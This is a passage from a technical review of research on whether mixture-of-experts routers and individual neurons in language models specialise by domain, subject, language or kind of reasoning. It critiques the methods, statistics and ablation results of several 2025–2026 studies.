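The paper also reports that a committee member in DeepSeek's layer 19 has 35.8 times the weight of an average non-member. But that average covers 60 non-members, and the router leaves 58 experts idle on any given token. If the 29.5% of the weight outside the committee went to just two experts, each committee member would have only about 1.2 times the weight of either one.

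The Gini coefficients have the same problem. If $k$ of $E$ experts share the weight equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is $1 - k/E$. This formula gives 0.88 for OLMoE, 0.91 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Qwen3, close to the reported averages of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Qwen3 has the highest value mainly because it has the most unused experts. The overlap between domains is therefore the important result.

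The filter in the second stage should make overlap harder to find, because it keeps the domains with the most distinctive routing. The paper does not report the cut-off or the scores. In DeepSeek's layer 3, all nine domains evidently passed, and all nine had the same top six experts. If their routing was distinctive there, the domains must have differed in how the router divided its weight, which a Jaccard score does not measure.

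### Which token, and which committee?

A bigger problem is that the study measures routing only at the last token of each prompt, unless it specifies otherwise. Neither the main text nor the appendices identify this token or give the prompt template. If every prompt ends with the same cue, as MMLU prompts commonly do, then in all nine domains the last token is the same and the model's next task is to produce one of the letters A to D. A high overlap could then result from the shared token and task, so it would be weak evidence about how the model routes law or mathematics.

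The researchers looked at other tokens in a small case study. In OLMoE and Qwen3, tokens such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" activated the same committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms were spread across many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax. But the router may simply send a common word to mostly the same experts wherever it occurs. Knowing which experts process "suppose" also does not show what they do with it.

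Committee membership also depends on $k$. In a repeat analysis of OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained. With 12 or 16 experts, fewer than 30% did.

A supplement tests DeepSeek-V2-Lite on C4, a collection of web text, using 100 samples in each of ten languages. Its four "domains" are groups of languages, so it does not compare subjects. Committees of one to four experts appeared here too, holding between 12% and 66% of the weight, so they are not limited to multiple-choice questions.

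Most of the committee members also changed. The C4 committees have 28 members across the 14 layers listed, and only 8 are on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member in total, so there may be a small core that is active on both collections. But a committee that looks the same across nine domains of one benchmark can still be mostly specific to that benchmark, much as neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning within each dataset. Language, format and probably the last token changed between MMLU and C4, so we can't tell which change explains why the other 20 members differ.

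### Switching experts off

To test whether the committee matters, the researchers masked it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and redistributed its weight to the remaining experts. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.39 to 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03 in the three layers featured in the main text, and to 0.19 or lower in all 11 layers tested. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to about a third or more.

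With masking in layer 26, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% of all questions right, so about one in twenty of its answers was correct. Picking letters at random would have gotten one in four right. The masking therefore seems to have broken the model's ability to give a usable answer, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about reasoning or knowledge.

The study did not mask random experts for comparison, a limitation the paper acknowledges. This matters because some committees are very small. In layer 10, the committee is a single expert, and masking it cut accuracy to 0.09. That could mean either that the expert is unusually important or that the masking procedure itself does damage. The results also combine all MMLU questions, so they can't show whether the committee is equally important in every domain.

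In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, which included a random control, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for experts that occasionally produce extremely large outputs. They found only three among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The same three appeared on general English text (C4 and WikiText-2), Chinese exam questions (C-Eval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). They were also the same before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

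Removing these three experts cut the model's GSM8K score from 89.6 to 42.4, while removing random experts left it at 89.8. Their necessity for this benchmark is therefore 0.53, and the random control shows that the damage depends on which experts are removed. This is much better evidence for a domain-invariant structure than there is for the committee, though the GSM8K scores show only that these experts matter for mathematics.

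The existence of Super Experts does not confirm that the committee exists, because the two groups are defined differently and differ in size. Su and colleagues chose Super Experts by the size of their outputs, whereas committee members are the experts the router weights most heavily. The committees in Qwen3's 48 layers have about 120 members in total.

### Ten million tokens from the Pile

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated Mixtral's analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that selects 4 of 32 experts per token. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile. For each expert $E$ and subset $u$, they calculated a *routing preference*:

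$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)} = \frac{p(E \mid u)}{p(E)}$$

The first fraction divides the subset's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. By Bayes' theorem, this equals the rate at which the subset's tokens go to the expert, divided by the expert's overall rate. A preference of 1 means that the expert receives the subset's tokens at the same rate as tokens overall. An average expert in gpt-oss-20b receives 12.5% of all tokens, so its preference for a subset would be 8 if the router sent it every token in that subset.

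In one early, one middle and one late layer, most preferences were close to 1. A few experts had strong preferences for GitHub or arXiv, but the layers as a whole did not divide into specialists for particular subsets. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that experts specialize in domains matching the Pile's subsets.

The method could miss narrower specialists, though. Suppose 5% of the tokens in court opinions are distinctively legal, and one expert receives all of them along with 12.5% of everything else. It then receives about 16.9% of the tokens in court opinions, so its preference for law is only 1.35, because ordinary words such as "the" and "of" dilute the effect. To find such an expert, a researcher would need to analyse the legal terms separately.

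Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert serves many unrelated, fine-grained features, which they call *superposed specialisation*. For example, they use their method to describe one expert as active on both C preprocessor directives and names of spices, and another as active on medical conditions and electronic components. Two topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without much interference.

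Their other argument concerns load balancing. Developers often penalize uneven use of experts during training. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. This argument seems less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens could hold thousands of documents, unless the penalty applied to smaller parts of each batch.

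To test the idea, they identified the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 topic clusters. If an expert's features all fell into one cluster, it would have a single narrow topic. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters would cover

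$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

Experts therefore cover many topics, but fewer than expected by chance. The chance figure is probably a little too high, because real clusters differ in size, which makes two features more likely to land in the same one. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline.

Predicting a single cluster is also too strict for a broad domain. Medicine might include separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. If the 50 clusters belonged to six broad domains of about eight clusters each, an expert that handled only one domain would cover around 7.4 clusters. The observed values are between this and chance. I think they still favour a mixture of topics, but less strongly than a comparison with one cluster suggests.

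The same paper shows that routing depends on both the word and its context. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from the current token alone and from SAE features, then scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The token alone scored 0.56 in OLMoE and 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b, while SAE features scored 0.74 and 0.73. Much of OLMoE's routing therefore follows from the token itself, which could explain why "the" activates the same experts in several domains.

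Other researchers have found experts that respond more to particular languages, and models that can still write code after losing half their experts. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert may be useful for Spanish without being useful only for Spanish. For example, an expert might receive 60% of Spanish tokens even though Spanish makes up only 5% of the tokens it processes. A study can call it a Spanish expert or a general one depending on which percentage it reports.

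### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the mathematics of the router. It multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get a score for each expert, so the scores of two tokens can differ only by a limited amount:

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

Tokens with similar vectors therefore receive similar scores. The paper proves a sharper version of this that focuses on the directions in which the vectors vary most. But tokens with similar scores can have different vectors, because some differences between vectors don't affect the scores. If legal and medical tokens activate the same experts, the model may still represent them very differently.

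This would also explain why texts from different domains sometimes use different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical texts in five models. Texts with similar average vectors tended to use similar experts, and texts from the same collection had more similar vectors than texts from different collections. Routing can therefore reflect broad domains, despite the paper's title. The researchers object to treating experts as specialists with roles that people can easily interpret.

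Researchers studying Ling-mini found that expert use can change considerably between the prompt and the answer. They compared pairs of prompts that asked, for example, about different concepts in the same style, or for mathematical solutions in different languages. The model used almost the same experts while reading both prompts in a pair. During the answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and it was not possible to tell from the prompts which would happen. The paired prompts probably share much of their wording, which could explain some of the initial similarity.

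In a more extreme case, gpt-oss-20b activated nearly identical experts in its deeper layers for a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. Shared wording can't explain this overlap. As the model answered the exam question, the experts it used became less similar to those it had used for the passage.

The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, choosing them by their use on one handwritten paragraph. This raised the model's loss by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but the loss rose substantially when they included the answers. A researcher who recorded only the prompts might have concluded that those 12 experts were enough for every domain.

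This may be partly due to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Removing the template made the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b less uniform across unrelated texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that these layers are already preparing the first words of the answer, which in gpt-oss-20b are much the same for every prompt. They found no comparable effect in a version of ERNIE 4.5 that does not write out its reasoning.

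Another of their experiments shows that style can strongly influence routing. They compared expert use in three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 competition problems. Expert use overlapped by about 60% between two writers' solutions to the same problem, and by roughly as much between one writer's solutions to different problems. It overlapped much more between two solutions by the same writer to the same problem. If the author of a text affects routing as much as the problem it solves, legal and medical samples by different authors could appear to differ by domain when they differ mainly in style.

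### What DBES measures

In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from nine benchmark sets and counted how often each expert was active, on generated tokens only. One score, *routing specialisation*, is the KL divergence of a domain's expert use from uniform use. Another, *domain isolation*, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's routing profile and those of the other domains.

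| Benchmark set | Qwen3-30B-Instruct: divergence | Qwen3-30B-Instruct: isolation | DeepSeek-R1: divergence | DeepSeek-R1: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| MedQA, test part (medicine) | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| SWE-bench (code) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
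| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues interpret a high divergence as domain-specific expertise, but it measures only how concentrated the routing is, as in the eight-expert example. Suppose three of Qwen3's 128 experts were active on every token in every domain, and the other five places were spread evenly over the remaining experts. The divergence would be 0.76 nats in every domain, more than the table gives for mathematics, even though routing would not depend on the domain.

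Isolation would be 0 in that case, so it is the more useful score here. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, isolation averages 0.56 over the nine sets, which means an average cosine similarity of 0.44, so expert use on generated tokens differs considerably between these benchmarks. The mixed-subject exam has the lowest isolation in all five models, as expected, because it overlaps with several other sets.

Isolation is less reliable for comparing models because it also depends on how concentrated the traffic is. Suppose one domain sends half of the experts 1.5 times the average traffic and the other half 0.5 times, and another domain does the same with an unrelated choice of experts. The isolation between them is 0.20. If the factors are 1.9 and 0.1, it rises to 0.45, although the two choices are still unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 spreads its tokens more evenly than Qwen3, so its lower isolation does not show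 that its domains share more of their most-used experts.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. MedQA counts as two domains because its development and test parts appear separately. If their routing is nearly identical, removing one would raise medicine's isolation in Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 0.57 to about 0.65. The two code benchmarks, one on solving programming problems and the other on repairing existing software, use noticeably different experts, according to the paper's activation maps. Law has only one benchmark, so its high isolation could come from the kind of answers that LegalBench requires.

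Wang, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen3-30B model on medical and legal text while biasing the router toward experts their scores had picked out. Accuracy in these subjects rose from 66% to 94.48%. Much of the increase could come from the additional medical and legal training, so the increase does not show that the chosen experts were already specialists.

Another of their measures could in principle test for a Standing Committee directly, but the reported figures don't fit its definition. It is defined as the share of ten-token stretches in which at least one expert stays active throughout. If a committee member were active on almost every token, the share would be close to 100%, but the average for Qwen3-30B-Instruct is only 0.98%. For two-token stretches the reported share is 25%, while random choices of 8 from 128 experts would have at least one expert in common about 41% of the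 time. The calculation must have used something narrower than all the active experts, perhaps only the top one, so the measure can't show whether the model has a Standing Committee.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Tokens recorded | What counts as a domain | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Specialization* | Last token of the prompt | Groups of exam subjects | Top experts overlap by about 0.87 |
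| Lasy and colleagues | All tokens of natural text | Subsets of the Pile | Most routing preferences are near 1 |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Prompts and answers separately | Mainly individual prompts and texts | Nearly equal use on some prompts, often different use in answers |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | Generated tokens | Benchmark sets | Average isolation of 0.56 in Qwen3-30B-Instruct |

The results conflict most clearly for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The committee study found that nearly all the model's top experts are the same across domains, while DBES found that two post-trained versions of it use quite different experts for different benchmarks. Token position probably explains much of the difference. The last token of a multiple-choice prompt may be identical in every domain, but an answer about a legal case shares few tokens with a fix to a program. The experiments on prompts and answers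 support this explanation, although they used other models.

But the definition of a domain also changed. All MMLU questions have the same format, which removes most differences in layout and task. The benchmarks in DBES differ in both, so its measure of isolation between domains includes those differences. The effect of subject is therefore likely to be smaller than DBES suggests and larger than routing at the last token of an MMLU prompt can show.

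The committee study and RouterInterp disagree mostly because they measure different things. An expert that handles spices, preprocessor directives and medical conditions could be active in every domain, so it could belong to a committee and still have many specialised roles. Both studies are evidence against the idea that each subject has its own expert. They differ on whether a few experts dominate, which cannot be determined from routing preferences because these compare each expert with its own overall rate of use.

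Some differences may also come from the models themselves. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite earlier work in which load balancing over small batches left models with the same expert use on every topic. Their mathematical explanation is that if all the token vectors in a batch share a component, the load-balancing penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a batch about a single subject, that component may be what identifies the subject. Testing the measures on small models with known specialisation would help show which ones can detect such a difference.

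A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. A researcher would run the specimen test set through Qwen3-30B-A3B, record the experts chosen for every token, and compare the domains using the same Jaccard score at the last prompt token, over the whole prompt, and over the answer. The overlap between two halves of the same domain would show the highest score to expect. The researcher would then repeat the comparison on words that occur in every domain, such as "the", and on technical terms. If the overlap is high only at the last token, the committee of shared experts is due to the prompt format. If the overlap stays high on ordinary words but falls on technical terms, the router does use specialist experts, but averaging over whole texts hides them.

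## Neurons and layers across subjects and languages

A model without experts has no router to pick out a few units, so the researcher has to decide which neurons count as belonging to a domain. Recent studies decide this in very different ways, which partly explains why they disagree about whether neurons specialise.

### How RACE scores a neuron

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, score each neuron by how much it contributes to the vector that its block adds to the residual stream. A feed-forward neuron with activation $a_j$ adds the vector $a_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is a fixed list of weights. The block's whole update, $\Delta r$, is the sum of these vectors. The neuron's score on one token is the length of its vector along the direction of the update:

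$$e_j = a_j\,w_j\cdot\frac{\Delta r}{\lVert\Delta r\rVert}, \qquad \sum_j e_j = \lVert\Delta r\rVert$$

If one neuron adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the update is (3, 4), which has length 5. The neurons score 1.8 and 3.2. A neuron whose contribution points against the update gets a negative score. Attention has no neurons in the strict sense, so Wang and colleagues treat each entry of the attention heads' combined output as a neuron.

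RACE ranks neurons for a domain by their average score over the domain's tokens, minus a margin for uncertainty about that average. The margin is meant to favour neurons that contribute steadily over neurons with a few large spikes, but with enough tokens it almost disappears. MBPP+, a set of Python problems, supplied 98,560 tokens. With that many, a neuron that scores 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest averages 0.1 and loses only about 0.005, so it ranks almost as high as a neuron that scores 0.1 on every token. A high RACE score therefore shows a large average contribution to the domain, but not necessarily a steady one.

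### Mathematics, code and Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons on MATH-500 (mathematics problems), MBPP+ and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). For each layer, they divided the number of neurons on all three top lists by the number on at least one. The last column gives this ratio for three random lists.

| Share of neurons selected | Attention | Feed-forward | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
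| Top 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| Top 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

Attention neurons overlap about three times as much as feed-forward neurons at 1%, and about twice as much at 10%. The chance level is the same for both, so it can't explain the gap. The feed-forward neurons are also far from separate, since their overlap of 0.085 is about 2,500 times the chance level.

The scores for mathematics and code come from tokens the model generated, while the scores for WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, come from text it was given. Some of the separation may therefore come from the difference between generating and processing text rather than from subject matter. The study also lacks a split-half ceiling, so it is unclear how much two samples of mathematics would overlap.

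To test how important the neurons were, Wang and colleagues excluded those that also ranked high on WikiText-2, then switched off the top 1% of the remaining neurons in each layer. The table shows Qwen3-4B's percentage accuracy with the neurons selected for code switched off.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Feed-forward neurons off | Attention neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (code, used for selection) | 82.3 | 3.2 | 65.9 |
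| HumanEval+ (code) | 83.5 | 1.2 | 80.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 87.3 | 75.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | 81.4 | 82.4 | 79.1 |

The feed-forward neurons have a necessity of 0.99 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for AMC, so they are much more important for code. The attention neurons, although they were the top ones for code, were more important for competition mathematics (0.21 for AMC) than for a second set of programming problems (0.04 for HumanEval+). The study has no random control, but switching off the feed-forward neurons that most opposed the update left HumanEval+ at 84.8%.

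Much of the specificity comes from the filter. When Wang and colleagues switched off the five feed-forward neurons in each layer that contributed most to code, without applying the filter, *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on WikiText-2. These neurons were therefore even more important for Wikipedia articles than for code. With the filter, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by only 3%, but a small rise is expected because the filter excludes the neurons most active on WikiText-2 from the set being switched off.

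Mathematics and code make a fairer comparison, because neither filter used the other domain. The filtered code neurons raised perplexity by 77% on code and 24% on mathematics, and the mathematics neurons raised it by 129% on mathematics and 25% on code. This is good evidence that the two sets of neurons differ in how much they matter to each domain, though each set also matters substantially to the other domain.

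Accuracy alone can mislead. Ablating the same five unfiltered neurons per layer cut accuracy on HumanEval+ from 83.5% to zero but left it at 74.3% on MBPP+. The model could still solve most of the Python problems in MBPP+, so it hadn't lost the ability to program. The ablation probably disrupted something particular to HumanEval+, such as the form of its prompts or answers.

Wang and colleagues also ranked neurons using only the first token of each answer. When they switched off the top 1% from this ranking, the model scored 76.8% on HumanEval+, compared with 1.2% when the ranking used more tokens. They attribute the difference to having fewer observations. The token's position may also matter, since the first token often begins an introductory phrase rather than code.

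A domain can also be much narrower than programming. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions, compact expressions that build a list or similar object, and switched off the ten feed-forward neurons in each layer that ranked highest for these statements. The number of MBPP+ answers containing a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. They interpret this as a change in style that largely preserves correctness. But they measured correctness only on the answers that still used comprehensions, and their examples of other answers include broken attempts, such as a list with the loop missing, so some of the drop may come from failed comprehensions.

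### Neurons for kinds of reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They built 46 tasks in four domains that brain research has linked to different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The language tasks cover English grammar and vocabulary, and the formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code.

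Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. One prompt might begin "The keys on the table" and need "are", while the other begins "The key on the table" and needs "is". Han and colleagues scored each feed-forward neuron by *attribution patching*:

$$\text{attribution} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}})\times\text{gradient}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer. The gradient shows how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes when that activation changes slightly. A neuron with activation 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a gradient of 0.2, scores 0.4. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, however active it is, so this method excludes many neurons that are active on all kinds of input.

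They summed the scores over each task's pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between tasks and the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when they ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on another task.

| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the same domain | Loss on other domains |
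|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Even 1% overlap is about 20 times the 0.05% expected from random sets of this size. Most of the selected neurons lie in the middle and later layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but even if they all lay in a quarter of the layers, it would be only 0.2%. The neurons for different kinds of reasoning are therefore mostly different, but they overlap more than expected by chance. At 3% overlap, two tasks share about 6 of every 100 selected neurons, and at 13% they share about 23.

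The separation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. For the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains, but for the top 5% it was only 1.4 times. Most of this drop reflects neurons that contribute to several domains. Larger sets also overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out, but chance overlap at 5% is only about 2.6%, and subtracting it raises the ratio only to 1.5.

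The ablation results point in the same direction as the overlap results, though the effect for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The size of the effects depends on the ablation method. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value from the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered scores by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 14.9 within physical reasoning. Replacing the activations with their average values lowered scores by only 8.0 and 1.8 points. The pattern remained, but the model could evidently do much of the reasoning without the information in these neurons.

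Tasks in the same domain also have similar prompts, and Han and colleagues tested whether this explains the result. They grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and compared the groups with the four domains, using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of similarity between the prompts' texts.

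This does not rule out similarity between the answers as an explanation. Arithmetic tasks end in numbers, grammar tasks in forms of a word, and most physical tasks in labels such as "floats" or "sinks". The attribution scores come from the position just before the answer, where neurons that distinguish between possible numbers could look like neurons for arithmetic. Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do most of the reasoning tasks, and found little separation among them. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so the method had little contrast to detect. Giving tasks from different domains the same answers, such as "yes" and "no", would be a better test.

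### Languages, code and school subjects

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) reach a more negative conclusion about subjects. They compared two sets of domains in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first set is English, Spanish, Chinese and code. The second is exam questions in quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences (including law), and elementary science.

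Their selection rule uses only the size of the activations. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation in each domain, $M_d$, and calculated the domain's share of the total:

$$\text{share}_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}}$$

A neuron whose activation averages 0.6 on Chinese and 0.1 on each of the other three domains has a share of 0.67 for Chinese. The researchers excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activation, then selected the 2% with the largest share for each domain, set them to zero and measured the damage. From this they subtracted the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

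Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for one language or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share that high for a school subject. Even so, a probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the subject without reserving neurons for it. (They report no word-based baseline for the probe, so its accuracy might come from vocabulary.)

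Switching off the neurons for one language or for code raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, while the loss on the other domains barely changed. The largest increase was 8.58 nats, for Chinese in Mistral-7B, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by more than 5,000.

The subject results are less clear than the paper suggests. Switching off a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others, averaged within each model. Armstrong and colleagues describe this damage as flat and report that the ratio of the first loss to the second never exceeds 2.4. These figures are inconsistent, because in the model where the other subjects lost 3.1 points, the matching subject lost at least 12.1, a ratio of at least 3.9. They also report that the neurons for elementary science damaged every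 subject, which makes the averages hard to interpret.

The paper also cites the tiny overlap between the selected sets as evidence that languages have separate neurons. The largest Jaccard similarity between two of these sets was 0.003, but two random sets of 2% of the neurons would have about 0.01, so the overlap is below chance. The selection rule produces this low overlap, because a neuron's shares add up to 1, so it cannot have more than half in each of two domains. Most pairs of school subjects overlap just as little, although Armstrong and colleagues find no separate neurons for subjects.

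### How far the two studies disagree

| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Kinds of reasoning, and English grammar and vocabulary | Languages and code; school subjects |
| Answers | Often different kinds in different domains | Next tokens for languages and code; multiple-choice letters for all subjects |
| Selection rule | Effect on the choice between two answers | Share of average activation |
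| Neurons selected | 0.1% | 2% |
| Ablation | Activation from the alternative prompt | Zero, with a random control |
| Damage to the same domain | 8 to 32 points | Languages and code: 1.8 to 3.4 nats; subjects: 12 to 18 points |
| Damage to other domains | 0.5 to 4 points | Languages and code: about zero; subjects: 3 to 8 points |

Two studies disagree about modularity, although switching off neurons seems to have done similar damage in both. Han and colleagues found that switching off the neurons for physical reasoning lowered performance by 16 points on other physical tasks and 4 points elsewhere, which they count as evidence of modularity. For school subjects, Armstrong and colleagues found corresponding drops of 12 to 18 points and 3 to 8 points, and concluded that subjects have no separate neurons. The ablations differ too much for an exact comparison, but these figures alone would not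 justify opposite conclusions.

The main disagreement is about which neurons to look for. A neuron might be equally active on biology and history questions but help choose the right answer only in biology. Armstrong and colleagues' rule would not select this neuron, but attribution patching could. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might identify other neurons. However, their questions use the same multiple-choice letters in every subject, so their results are less likely than Han and colleagues' to reflect differences in the answers. Applying both selection rules to both sets of tasks would show whether the tasks or the rules matter more.

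The studies agree more closely about mathematics and code. Han and colleagues found that tasks in the two subjects share many neurons, and RACE's code neurons contributed somewhat to mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues found that switching off code neurons cut accuracy on GSM8K by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random ones. They tested only 150 questions, and switching off a random set changed accuracy by 5 to 8 points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A neuron that looks specific to code when code is compared with English prose may well contribute to mathematics too.

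### What language neurons respond to

The cleanest separation in these studies is between languages, but languages differ in script and vocabulary as well as grammar. Researchers usually find language neurons with LAPE, which selects neurons that are active mainly on one or a few languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested what such neurons respond to by writing the same sentences in a different script (*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*).

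They automatically rewrote Hindi, Chinese and other non-Latin text in Latin letters and selected the language neurons again. If the original neurons responded to Hindi as a language, most of them should have been selected for both versions, but the Jaccard similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.3. The overlap between the neurons for romanised text and those for English was close to zero, so the models did not treat the romanised text as English. Romanised Hindi with and without accent marks also produced largely different sets.

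Next, they shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys much of the grammar but keeps the script and vocabulary. Most of the same neurons still qualified. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean, the similarity between the two sets often exceeded 0.7. This overlap also makes the romanisation result more convincing, because it shows that repeating the selection can give similar sets.

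Verma and colleagues conclude that language neurons mainly respond to surface form. The experiments support this, but "surface form" covers more than script. Romanising a sentence also replaces nearly all its tokens, so neurons that respond to particular tokens would produce the same result. The sets of neurons for original-script and romanised text also partly overlap. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, their similarity reached about 0.3, which means that two equally large sets share 46% of their neurons. Larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so unfamiliarity with it is a less likely explanation for the difference between the sets.

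Their ablations are harder to interpret. They conclude that the neurons that matter most for generating text are those that survive a change of script or word order. The word-order results support this. Removing the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.08 for neurons found only in the unshuffled text. The script results suggest the opposite. Replacing activations with averages from the other language changed perplexity by only about 5% for the neurons that survived romanisation. For neurons found only in the original script, the same replacement raised perplexity by half for English and lowered it by 69% for Hindi, where the model switched to writing English.

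If language neurons respond to script, languages that share a script should share some of these neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tests this more directly than LAPE can, because it compares the full range of a neuron's activations. For each neuron, it splits seven languages into two groups whose activations overlap as little as possible and assigns the neuron to the smaller group, so a neuron can belong to several languages.

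In Llama-3.1-8B, 93% of the neurons assigned to Chinese also belonged to at least one other language, most often Japanese alone. Replacing the activations of the neurons specific to Chinese with averages from other languages raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01 nats. Doing the same to the 232 neurons that belonged to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese text and 0.92 on Japanese. These results fit the evidence about script, because the two languages share many written characters but are not closely related.

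Script cannot be the whole explanation, because English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use the Latin alphabet, yet each had its own neurons in the same model. Even French and Spanish, which are closely related, shared relatively few neurons. Neurons could distinguish these languages by vocabulary and common letter sequences, without any of them responding to grammar.

A difference between English and "multilingual" text has several possible causes, and the choice of languages determines which of them a test can detect. A test on text from EuroParl, which is mostly in the Latin alphabet, would mostly miss the effect of script. Serbian would help isolate that effect because people routinely write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Comparing French with Spanish changes the language while keeping the script fixed.

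A neuron's label also depends on which other languages are in the comparison. Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese, so their method would label a neuron as Chinese if it responded to both Chinese and Japanese.

### Profiles over layers

Some claims concern whole layers. A *layer profile* gives one number per layer, such as the share of a domain's neurons that lie there. In the models Han and colleagues studied, the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, but the domains shared few neurons. The profiles differed in the early layers, where only the language neurons were numerous.

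In June 2026, researchers used a different kind of profile, which measures how closely a linear map can approximate each feed-forward block. A linear map only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. If it approximates a block well, the block's nonlinear function makes little difference on the text being tested. The profiles for WikiText, a novel and a set of mathematics puzzles correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.99. They shifted between texts by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by about 0.20 at most.

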